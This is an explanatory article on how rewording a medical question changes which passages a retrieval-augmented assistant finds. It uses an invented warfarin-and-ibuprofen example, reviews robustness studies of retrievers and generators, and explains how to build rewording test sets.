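# Retrieval variance in medical assistants: how rewording a question changes the evidence and the advice

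## How a medical assistant finds its evidence

Many assistants that answer medical questions use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and a language model then writes an answer from the text the search returned. Developers choose this design mainly because medical knowledge changes faster than they retrain language models, and because clinicians want to see the source behind a recommendation. With RAG, an answer can use and cite a guideline from last month. But the search results depend on the wording of the question, so two patients who ask the same thing in different words can get advice based on different evidence.

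### From a question to a cited answer

Designers first choose which documents the assistant will search. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 published studies to identify the conventional design of a medical RAG system, built one, and had eighteen medical experts check each stage. Their corpus combined 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, with 18 textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, Wikipedia, and guidelines from nine organisations. A hospital might instead search only its own protocols.

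A textbook is too long to give a language model whole and too broad to compare with a single question, so developers cut documents into passages, usually of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Longer passages include more context but also more irrelevant text, while shorter ones are easier to match but may lack the sentence needed to understand them (*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, 2026). A careless cut can leave "do not combine with anticoagulants" in one passage and the name of the drug in the one before. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) ended passages only at a full stop and kept each within one section of a textbook. In early trials they had cut at fixed lengths regardless of structure, and the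 system did about as well as one with no search. The best length also depends on the type of question. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026) compared sizes in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* and found that exam-style questions did best with passages of 128 tokens and scientific ones with 2,048.

The retriever, the part that ranks passages against the question, has two common ways of comparing them. The older one counts shared words. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a passage D for a question Q by adding up a contribution from each question word w:

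score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, D) × (a + 1) / [ f(w, D) + a × (1 − b + b × |D| / L) ]

Here f(w, D) is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage D, |D| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length, and a and b are constants that the developer sets. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain, so "warfarin" counts for far more than "take". Each further repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same word counts. A question word that does not occur in the passage adds zero to the score, even if the passage contains a perfect synonym.

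The newer way compares meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system embeds every passage in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and looks for the passages nearest to it. This lets "Advil" match "ibuprofen", which a count of shared words cannot do. But the nearest passages are not always useful evidence. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever that Kim and colleagues used returned passages about the comic-book character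 Poison Ivy.

Comparing a question with every vector in a large corpus is slow. Systems can instead use an approximate index, which follows links between neighbouring vectors but occasionally misses a close match. On their full corpus, Stepanyan and McDermott processed less than one question a second with the exhaustive comparison and about fifty with an approximate index. Some systems also merge a BM25 ranking with an embedding ranking, or add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's candidates. Sultana and colleagues tried both, giving the reranker up to 150 candidates and keeping six passages.

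Once the passages are ranked, the system sends only the k highest-ranked, the top-k, to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Stepanyan and McDermott use five passages, *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses five, and Kim and colleagues use sixteen. Developers keep k small because extra passages bring noise, and Sultana and colleagues observed that much longer contexts could lower accuracy. The cut-off depends only on rank, so passage k + 1 is left out entirely even if it scored just a thousandth of a point below passage k. Nothing in the generator's input indicates that the excluded passage exists.

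This would matter less if the top-k contained more good evidence. In the pipeline that Kim and colleagues built, the experts judged only 21.8% of the top sixteen passages relevant (three or four per question), and for 31% of questions they found none. With so few useful passages, a search that drops one may lose the only passage with a particular fact.

The generator receives the question and the remaining passages, with an instruction to cite them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) writes this as y = LLM(q, R(q)), where q is the question, R(q) the retrieved passages and y the answer. Because q appears twice, rewording the question can change the answer either by changing which passages are retrieved or by directly changing the generator's input.

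### An invented example: warfarin and ibuprofen

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and wants something for a headache. The British National Health Service page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells such patients not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has said it is OK, because it raises the chance of bleeding. It gives paracetamol as the safe alternative. *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* reports that taking warfarin with a drug of ibuprofen's class carries nearly twice the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding as taking warfarin alone.

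The patient asks an assistant "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and, on another day, "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen. The table gives invented similarity scores for five invented passages, with each passage's rank in brackets. The assistant uses k = 3.

| Passage | "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin: when to take it, blood tests | 0.84 (1) | 0.68 (5) |
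| Ibuprofen: doses, taking it with food | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (3) |
| Warfarin and other medicines: a long list, with the ibuprofen warning in one line | 0.79 (3) | 0.74 (4) |
| Advil: what it treats, how fast it works | 0.72 (4) | 0.83 (1) |
| Living with a blood thinner: cuts, sport, dentists | 0.70 (5) | 0.79 (2) |

For the first wording, the interaction warning ranks third and narrowly makes the cutoff. The assistant answers that the patient should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, explains the bleeding risk, and cites the warning. For the second wording, the warning's score falls from 0.79 to 0.74, two passages that use the patient's own vocabulary overtake it, and it ranks fourth, missing the cutoff by 0.01. The assistant now writes from passages on Advil, ibuprofen doses and everyday life with a blood thinner. It answers that Advil relieves headaches, that the patient should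 take the lowest dose that works, with food, and that people on blood thinners should watch for unusual bruising. Each sentence has a citation, but the answer omits the one piece of advice the patient needed, which was to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it.

It hardly matters here that the question about a "blood thinner" is vaguer than the one about "warfarin". The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the official US text for the packet, warns anyone who takes a "blood thinning (anticoagulant)" drug, without naming warfarin. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* supports applying the warning beyond warfarin. It cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on oral anticoagulants in which use of such painkillers was associated with roughly double the gastrointestinal bleeding. An assistant that cannot tell which blood thinner the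 patient takes should still give the warning.

A real assistant might mention the interaction anyway, since it is textbook material and a capable generator could add it without a passage to cite. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is a weak safeguard. Where the search had failed to find evidence for an essential fact, they compared how fully answers covered that fact with and without RAG. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, coverage fell from 46.7% without RAG to 39.4% with it. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 58.1% to 56.4%. Both models are old, and stronger ones may omit less, but the drops suggest that incomplete passages can lead a model to leave out things it would otherwise have included.

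Something similar to the invented case happened in a deployed assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A case study in *MAM-AI* (2026) describes two near-identical questions that got different answers because the retriever returned different passages. It returned a management protocol for one question and only a definition for the other. Both passages came from the same document, so the guidance was in the corpus for both questions.

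### Consistent and correct

A rewording, such as the patient's second question, is a differently phrased question that should receive the same medical answer. Retrieval variance is the change in the retrieved passages across rewordings or exact repeats of the same question. Repeat-run variation covers only exact repeats, but it includes changes in the answer as well as in the passages. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models in medicine similarly distinguishes repeated runs under identical conditions from runs under different ones.

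None of these terms refers to whether an answer is correct. An assistant that omits the bleeding warning for both wordings is consistent, but its answer is dangerous both times. Answers can also differ and both be sound. Asked how to treat a tension headache, an assistant may recommend paracetamol for one wording and rest and fluids for another. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* ties the difference to the form of the answer. If a question has one short correct answer, a system that gets every rewording right must be consistent, whereas long answers can be accurate and still differ. Most medical advice comes in long answers. A checker who went through the second warfarin answer sentence by sentence might find nothing false in it, and would find the omission only by comparing it with the first answer or with a list of what an adequate answer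 must contain.

### Why users and developers miss it

The patient in the example sees one answer at a time. People don't usually reword a question several times to check whether the advice holds, and the assistant gives no sign that a slightly different phrase would have brought up a warning. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that omissions are hard to recognise, because an otherwise coherent answer can leave out something essential.

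Citations do little to help, because they show where a statement came from but not which passage ranked fourth. The second answer's references are genuine, and a careful patient who followed them would find pages that support what the answer says about doses and bruising. Citations can also be poor support for what an answer does contain, as they often were in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues. The experts judged fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the two models cited to be relevant.

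Developers see many answers, but they usually average the results, and an average can hide the problem completely. For example, a system might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If rewording the questions turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 80% even though a fifth of the answers have changed between right and wrong. Similarly, in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern in language models on factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy changed modestly, while mismatch rates reached more than 23%.

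Repeating a question word for word can also change the answer. In *Performance of large language models*, an early test on a radiation and cancer biology exam, GPT-3.5 answered the same 335 questions five times and scored between 201 and 208, yet between 21% and 33% of its responses changed from one attempt to the next. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and these figures should not be applied to current models. But any system's score can stay level while its answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

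### Where variation enters

Four things can change between one answer and another: the wording of the question, the search, the corpus and the generator.

Of these factors, the patient controls only the wording. It affects both appearances of q in the formula and can greatly change what the search finds. In the general-knowledge tests of *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, two rewordings of a question shared, on average, between 27% and 52% of all the passages retrieved for either one, depending on the dataset.

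The search includes the embedding model, the index, the reranker and the value of k. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran each search five times with settings and random seeds fixed. They got the same passages in the same order every time, both from exhaustive indexes and from approximate ones, which many engineers suspect of returning different results at random. Results may be less consistent on a hosted service whose settings the developer does not control. When they ran the same questions through different embedding models, any two models agreed on only 43% to 54% of the top fifty documents, so upgrading the embedding model can change the evidence for every question at once.

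The corpus changes whenever someone adds or withdraws a guideline. Wang and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920 and repeated 100 searches. On average, a fifth of the original top fifty documents dropped out, although the loss for individual questions ranged from 8% to 36%. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so the average loss is about what would be expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. The remaining documents kept their order. The new ones had pushed others below the cut-off, as happened to the warfarin warning. This is often desirable, since a new guideline ought to displace an old one, but a new document can just as easily push out a warning that nothing else in the top-k repeats.

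The generator's answer can vary even when the question and the passages stay fixed. Language models normally pick each word partly at random. Developers can switch this off by setting the temperature to zero, but the output may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The differences arose because the load on the server varied. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which affects the rounding, and occasionally a rounding difference changes which word the model picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Most such differences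 will be as harmless as that one, but they complicate testing, because a developer who tries each wording once cannot tell whether a changed answer came from the wording or from the generator's own variation. Separating the two requires running every wording several times against the same index and an unchanged copy of the corpus.

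## Why a small rewording brings back different passages

When a patient rewords a question, the retriever compares different words or a different vector with the same corpus. How much the results change depends on how far the new wording shifts the passages' scores and how close together those scores were before.

### Near-ties at the cut-off

Suppose a rewording moves each passage's score by at most ε, up or down. The passage in place k can then lose at most ε while the passage in place k + 1 gains at most ε, so they cannot swap if they started at least 2ε apart. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, give the rule for the whole top-k. The same k passages are certain to survive only if

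s(k) − s(k + 1) ≥ 2ε

where s(k) is the score of the passage in place k. In the warfarin example, the gap between third and fourth place for the first wording was 0.07, so the top three were safe only if no score moved by more than 0.035. Switching to "Advil" and "blood thinner" moved one of the scores by 0.16.

If rewording shifts every passage's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, because the gaps between scores stay the same. For embeddings scaled to length one, the gap between passages A and B is q · (A − B). If rewording changes the question's vector q by d, the gap changes by d · (A − B). Rewording can therefore change their order only if it moves the question in the direction that separates the two passages. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" does this, since it moves the question towards pages that use the brand name. A longer rewrite that keeps "ibuprofen" and "warfarin"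 might change the ranking less.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives an idea of how small the gaps between passages' scores are. They kept the questions the same and rounded the embedding model's internal numbers to four bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small and fairly recent model, rounding changed the first-ranked result for 33% of queries on average across four collections, one of them medical. When they trained the same model to sort texts into categories, rounding changed only 4% of its answers. Zhou and colleagues trace the difference to training. A classifier learns to separate the correct category from every other one, whereas a retriever learns to separate a relevant passage from only a sample of irrelevant ones, so two passages that were never compared in training may have very similar scores. Lower in the ranking,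 around a cut-off of five or ten results, the gaps were about ten times too small for the rule to guarantee anything in practice. Zhou and colleagues did not study wording, but a change of vocabulary probably moves the scores further than rounding does.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for the small gaps between similarity scores. As the number of dimensions grows, unrelated vectors get closer to being at right angles to one another, so their scores bunch together and smaller disturbances can reorder them. Trained embeddings are not randomly distributed, so this explains a tendency but does not predict the gap for any particular question.

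Some near-ties are harmless. If two leaflets carry the same warning, it makes no difference which of them gets in.

### Everyday words and technical text

Patients write "water tablets" where a guideline has "diuretics", and BM25 cannot match the two. Embeddings solve only part of this problem.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested eight embedding retrievers, including recent ones built on large language models. On MS MARCO, a set of real web-search questions, replacing one word of each question with a synonym lowered the ranking score by 22% to 27%. This score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Paraphrasing the whole question lowered it less, by 13% to 20%. The newer retrievers did little better than the older ones on either test.

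Question length may explain part of this. MS MARCO questions average six words, so substituting one word changes a sixth of an average question. On HotpotQA, where questions average nearly eighteen words, paraphrasing lowered performance by only about 3%. "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" has seven words, and the guideline uses different terms for both drugs.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a sensible synonym. Li and colleagues chose the substitutes automatically, and one of their examples changes "come out" to "arriving out", which people wouldn't type. The test also included no medical questions. Embedding models have probably learned common lay terms such as "blood thinner" well, because these appear all over the web, but they may handle regional or old-fashioned terms less well.

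A lay term can also cover more than the technical one. Many people call aspirin a blood thinner, although it works differently from warfarin, so passages on aspirin are not entirely wrong results for a search on "blood thinner". In a corpus that mixes patient leaflets with research papers, everyday wording tends to retrieve the leaflets and technical wording the papers, so two people with the same question may get answers from different kinds of source.

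### Misspelled drug names

Misspelling "warfarin" as "warfrin" removes the most informative word from the question. BM25 finds no passage containing "warfrin", so it ranks passages by the remaining words. An embedding model usually splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, and the fragments of "warfrin" differ from those of "warfarin", so the question's vector changes. Drug names are especially vulnerable to this problem because they are long and rare, and the whole question can depend on one of them.

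The broadest test of such errors is by Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*. They changed questions in four ways, making them less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. For grammar they either inserted typing errors or translated the question into Afrikaans and back. They ran the results through two embedding retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, and nine generators with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of general questions, none of them medical. Their main measure for the search was Recall@5, which reflects whether the correct answer appears in the top five passages. It fell by about 15% on average. (These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 51% counts as 15%.)

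Typing errors reduced Contriever's Recall@5 by 22.2% and ModernBERT's by 14.8%. When Cao and colleagues counted the top 100 passages instead of the top five, Contriever's loss shrank to 12.0%, and their recall scores for ModernBERT imply a loss of about 6%. Most of the missing passages had therefore only moved down the ranking. A generator that receives just five passages still misses them, but a reranker working on a longer list can recover some, as Cao and colleagues confirmed.

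Contriever dates from 2021, and newer retrievers handle typing errors much better. In the test by Li and colleagues, misspelling one word lowered Contriever's score on MS MARCO by about 42%, but lowered the scores of three recent general-purpose models, Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE, by only 6% to 12%. The scores of two other recent retrievers, specialised for complex reasoning, fell by around 27%. Misspelling a drug name could still lower scores by more than these averages, because the test misspelled ordinary words too.

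The most useful figures for medicine come from Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. They combined four retrievers with three generators, making twelve pipelines, and changed each question in five ways: adding redundant detail, making the tone more formal, making the question ambiguous, putting typing errors into 10% of the words, and putting them into 25%. GPT-4o wrote the first three kinds. One of the three question sets was BioASQ, which had 378 biomedical questions and a corpus of 14.9 million PubMed articles. The table gives Recall@5 on BioASQ, in per cent.

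| Retriever | Original | Redundant detail | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, text only | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| BM25, text and title | 39.3 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 | 32.4 | 29.0 |
| BGE-base (embedding) | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Contriever (embedding) | 34.9 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 25.2 |

When a tenth of the words contained typing errors, every retriever lost between 16% and 21% of its recall. With a quarter of the words misspelled, text-only BM25 lost 34% of its recall on BioASQ and BGE-base lost 23%. BM25 still found slightly more of the evidence, but only because it had started well ahead. These losses do not support the conclusion Perçin and colleagues draw from their three question sets together, that BM25 withstands typing errors better than embeddings do.

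Perçin and colleagues warn that a spell checker, the obvious remedy for typos, may be inaccurate on specialist terms. In medicine, a wrong correction could be worse than the original error. Quinidine, a drug for irregular heartbeat, is two letters away from quinine, an antimalarial, and a checker that changed one to the other would make the search retrieve passages about the wrong drug.

### Politeness, slang and the patient's story

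Words that don't change a question's meaning can still change the search results. Every word influences the question's embedding, so a chatty opening can move it closer to chatty passages. BM25 gives "please" very little weight, but it gives a rare word a lot, even if the word is irrelevant.

Politeness had the smallest effect in *Out of Style*, reducing Recall@5 by 6.5% on average and by less than 2% for Contriever on two of the four question sets. Informal wording produced the largest single loss, 40.41%, for Contriever on MS MARCO, where the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages fell from about 25% to 15%. The newer ModernBERT lost 15.6% on the same question set. The informal rewrites were somewhat exaggerated. For example, "Who is Liu Bei's child?" became "Hey, so, do you know who Liu Bei's kid is?".

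Length alone does not explain the losses in recall. Informal rewriting added nearly fourteen tokens to the average question, but translating a question into Afrikaans and back left it slightly shorter and still reduced recall by about 20%.

Real patients are more likely to add background than slang, and the redundant-detail column of the BioASQ table is the closest match to added background. In that column, text-only BM25 lost 45% of its recall and fell from the best of the four retrievers to the worst, while BGE-base lost only 8%. A developer who compared the two on tidy questions would choose BM25, which could well be the wrong choice for patients who give background before asking their question.

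In an invented example, a woman writes that her mother, a retired florist in Cornwall, takes warfarin and now has a headache, and asks if her mother can take ibuprofen. In a medical corpus, "florist" and "Cornwall" are among the rarest words in the message, so BM25 gives them some of the highest weights. An article on skin allergies in florists could outrank one on bleeding.

The test added more extra detail than most patients would. In one example, GPT-4o expanded an eight-word question about the date of the Cannes film festival to 42 words, adding remarks on the festival's fame and the picturesque city. The BioASQ losses therefore show which retriever is more sensitive to extra detail, but a real patient's message might reduce either one's performance less. Developers also can't simply remove the background, because a patient's age, pregnancy or kidney disease may look like narrative but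 still need to change the answer.

Similar caution applies to the ambiguity column. Perçin and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the questions unclear, for instance by replacing a specific word with a more general one. Some of the altered questions will no longer have the same correct answer as the original, so they are not rewordings in the sense used here, and a search that returns different passages for them may be working properly. Of the five changes, formal tone is the cleanest test of rewording, and it lowered scores by between 3% and 16%.

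All these recall figures understate how much the passages change. A reworded search can return five entirely different passages and still count as a success if one of them contains the answer. Questions that gain the evidence after rewording also offset those that lose it.

### From changed passages to changed answers

A good generator might make up for a poorer search, so Cao and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the final answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, rewording reduced the accuracy of RAG systems by 22.53% on average, compared with 10.78% for the same language models without retrieval. Informal wording hardly affected the models without retrieval, which suggests that it reduced the accuracy of RAG systems almost entirely by making the search worse. These figures compare losses in accuracy, so they do not show that the models answered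 better without retrieval.

Larger generators reduced the loss from some kinds of rewording but not others. On hard-to-read PopQA questions, the loss fell from 22.4% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 16.3% for one with 72 billion. For questions translated into another language and back, it was about 33% at both sizes. A more capable generator can make better use of the passages it receives, but it cannot use passages the search missed.

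Round-trip translation did the most harm, cutting answer accuracy by 22% to 34% depending on the question set. But part of this drop probably came from damaged names rather than changed wording. In examples that Cao and colleagues print, translation turns the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey" and a man called Michael Jack into "Michael Jacques". A system may then fail because the question names someone else. The researchers' manual check of 250 rewrites found that about 95% kept the original answer, but it accepted up to two changed characters in a name, enough to turn quinine into quinidine, a different drug. Damaged names cannot explain the whole drop, however, because translation cut recall by 29% on PopQA but by about 15% on EntityQuestions, whose questions are just as full of names. The translation figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect of changed grammar.

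On BioASQ the search was not always the main problem. Perçin and colleagues compared the change in each final answer with the change in recall, and also with the change in the answer when the generator received only correct documents. They expressed each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. For BGE-base with the generator Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

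| Change to the question | Correlation with the search | Correlation with the generator given correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant detail | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Formal tone | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typos, 10% of words | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typos, 25% of words | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Typing errors seem to have harmed answers mainly by disrupting the search. Redundant detail and ambiguity made the generator's answers worse even when it had the right documents. On Natural Questions, a set of ordinary web searches, changes in the search were the better predictor for all five kinds of change to the question. So a developer who traces errors to the retriever in general-knowledge tests may not find the same cause for medical questions. The correlations are all weak, though, and leave most of the variation unexplained.

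The generators in both studies are now old. Perçin and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Current models would probably ignore padding more easily, but they would still depend on the passages the search returned.

### Assistants that decide whether to search

The system described so far always searches before it answers. Many newer systems, known as adaptive RAG, let the language model decide whether to search, which saves time and avoids adding irrelevant passages when the model can already answer the question. Rewording a question can therefore also change the evidence by changing whether the system searches at all.

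Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested two such designs on six sets of general questions. DRAGIN starts a search when the probabilities of the model's next words suggest that it is unsure. Search-o1 lets the model write its own search requests as it reasons. They used machine-made variants of the questions and also collected two human rewrites for each of 600 questions.

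With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the human rewrites changed whether the model searched in up to 55% of cases, counting questions where only one of the two rewrites had this effect. On one question set, SQuAD, the rate stayed between 43% and 45% at every temperature from 0 to 1, so random word choice was not the main cause. In a medical assistant, such a change would mean that one patient gets an answer based on a current guideline while another gets one based only on the model's training.

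Some flips may have been reasonable responses to vaguer questions rather than mistakes. The human rewrites were much shorter than the originals, and the instructions let volunteers drop information as long as the same answer still fitted. In one example, a question about which of two films had the older director became a question about who was born first, which asks for a person instead of a film.

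It is still unclear whether larger models flip less, because Jang and colleagues report flip rates only for QwQ-32B. They do report how much machine-made rewordings changed the number of searches for both QwQ-32B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With Search-o1 on SQuAD, the number changed by 30% to 36% for QwQ-32B and by 9% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts, it changed by 78% to 88% and 40% to 54%, respectively. With DRAGIN on 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, it changed less for the larger model. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families and only QwQ-32B is a reasoning model. With Search-o1 on the questions requiring several facts, QwQ-32B was much more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B, but spelling errors still cut its accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. Both models have since been superseded.

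Spelling errors also led models to skip needed searches in up to 9.4% of cases. This is a problem for drug names, where a misspelling is a good reason to look something up.

When a question needs several searches, a small difference at the start can grow, because a poor result leads to a worse next request. In the example about the two film directors, the first two requests were almost identical for both wordings. By the fourth, the model given the reworded question was searching for the director of a Korean film and no longer finding the evidence. A medical question could go wrong in the same way if the system must identify a drug, then its class, then the interaction.

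### Passage size and other settings

Retrieved passages can also change when the wording stays the same, and this is easy to mistake for an effect of rewording. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, kept 500 questions fixed and varied the system's settings. With 80-token passages, no rewording could have recovered the answers to 23 questions, because cutting the text had split the answer or left it in a fragment that the system discarded before any search began. With 140-token passages, this happened to only three questions.

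Retrieving five passages instead of two increased the share of questions for which the search found the right source from 73% to 83%. The answers were best with three passages and got worse with more. The generator, FLAN-T5-base, is small and very old, and five passages nearly filled its 512-token input limit, so the decline may not apply to current models. The gain in retrieval is more likely to apply.

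These settings can improve or worsen the results for every wording without making different wordings retrieve the same passages. They also affect how much a rewording matters. With a larger k, a passage can fall further in the ranking before it drops out, as the typing-error results showed, and different passage boundaries create different near-ties. A developer who changes the passage size and the test questions at the same time cannot tell which change altered the evidence. The embedding model's numerical precision also needs to stay fixed, since Zhou and colleagues point out that two servers running the same model at different precisions can answer the same query differently.

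## Writing test questions that differ only in wording

To find out how much an assistant's advice depends on wording, a tester needs several rewordings of each question. Language models can write thousands of them, but some will change the question's meaning, and the tester has to remove those.

### Starting from patients' questions

The best source is questions that patients have typed, taken from the assistant's own logs, with identifying details removed, or from a public collection. For *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* (2020), McCreery, Katariya and colleagues took 1,524 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had doctors write two new versions of each. The first kept the intent but changed the sentence as much as possible. The second used similar keywords but changed the meaning so that the original answer would be wrong or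 irrelevant. For example, one patient asked whether hepatitis A means avoiding alcohol for some weeks, and a doctor wrote a second version about whether the infection can spread through shared bottles.

A test needs both kinds of question, because without look-alikes, an assistant that gave everyone the same cautious paragraph would get a perfect score for consistency. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found a milder case of this problem among models that answer questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B when the wording changed. But it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the smaller model.

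Before anyone rewords a question, a clinician should list what an adequate answer must contain. For the warfarin question, that is advice to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, because of the bleeding risk, and to take paracetamol instead. A rewording is acceptable if that list would still be right and complete, even if the question's meaning changes slightly. For example, McCreery and colleagues let their doctors change "I'm a 22-y-o female" to "My 26 year old daughter" where this would not affect the reply.

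Each rewording should also change only one thing, and the tester should label what changed: spelling, lay or technical terms, brand or generic names, length, tone, or positive or negative framing. In the X-ray test, synonym swaps such as "pneumothorax" for "collapsed lung" changed 6% to 8% of answers. Changes in phrasing, such as asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25% to 35%. A test set of mostly synonyms would have made the same models look several times steadier. In an assistant that searches, synonyms could well change more answers than phrasing does, since retrievers are sensitive to vocabulary, but the tester could see this only if the rewordings were labelled.

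### Rewordings that change the question

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured the damage from careless rewording. The researchers had a language model reword questions from HotpotQA, once with the correct answer in view and once without it. Their RAG system gave exactly the right answer to 37.0% of the original questions, 36.4% of the rewordings written with the answer in view, and 27.4% of those written without it. One rewording turned a question about a person's nationality, with the answer "American", into a question about ethnic background.

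A tester who saw only the first and last figures would conclude that rewording makes the system lose a quarter of its correct answers, but nearly all of that loss probably came from the test questions. Seeing the answer may also have led the model to choose easier wordings, although the researchers found no case where the full answer leaked into a question. Even a partial leak matters in a test of retrieval. For example, a checker should reject a rewording that borrows "bleeding" from the expected answer, because the word helps the retriever find the warning.

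For questions with long answers, the researchers left the answer out and reported, without figures, that the problem did not arise. That is a weak basis for medical testing, because a change in what the question asks is harder to notice when there is no single-word answer to compare.

When the true rate of change is low, a few rewordings that alter a question's meaning can greatly inflate the measured rate. Suppose that wording alone changes 5% of an assistant's answers, and that 5% of the rewordings in the test ask a different question and get a different answer. The measured rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%, almost double the true rate.

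### What automatic checks miss

The easiest check is to embed both questions and keep the rewording if the two vectors are similar enough. Cao and colleagues required a similarity above 0.7, but in their manual check only 86.7% of the typing-error rewrites from Natural Questions kept the original meaning.

Similarity scores are especially poor at detecting negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Any threshold that accepted the harmless rewording would also accept the negation. Numbers are also a problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on invented financial text and found that the models generally struggled with details such as the difference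 between 2% and 20%. A similarity check may well miss a tenfold change in a dose for the same reason.

The same check can reject good rewordings. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC" was 0.06 and 0.25 with two general-purpose embedding models, and 0.74 with a medical model. The effect would be smaller in a whole question, because the other words match.

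Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, handle negation better. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical exam questions. They told it not to change numbers, negation, timing, the side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. A rewording passed if at least two of three entailment models classified each version as following from the other. A clinician rejected only 15 of the 1,776 that passed.

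That is reassuring about the rewordings that passed, though it rests on one clinician's judgement. The clinician did not review the 224 that failed, so some of those may have been sound. Requiring entailment in both directions is also stricter than a medical test needs. "I take warfarin" implies "I take a blood thinner", but not the reverse, so the check could discard a patient's wording that calls for the same warning. It therefore tends to favour near-literal rewordings, which probably change the search results least.

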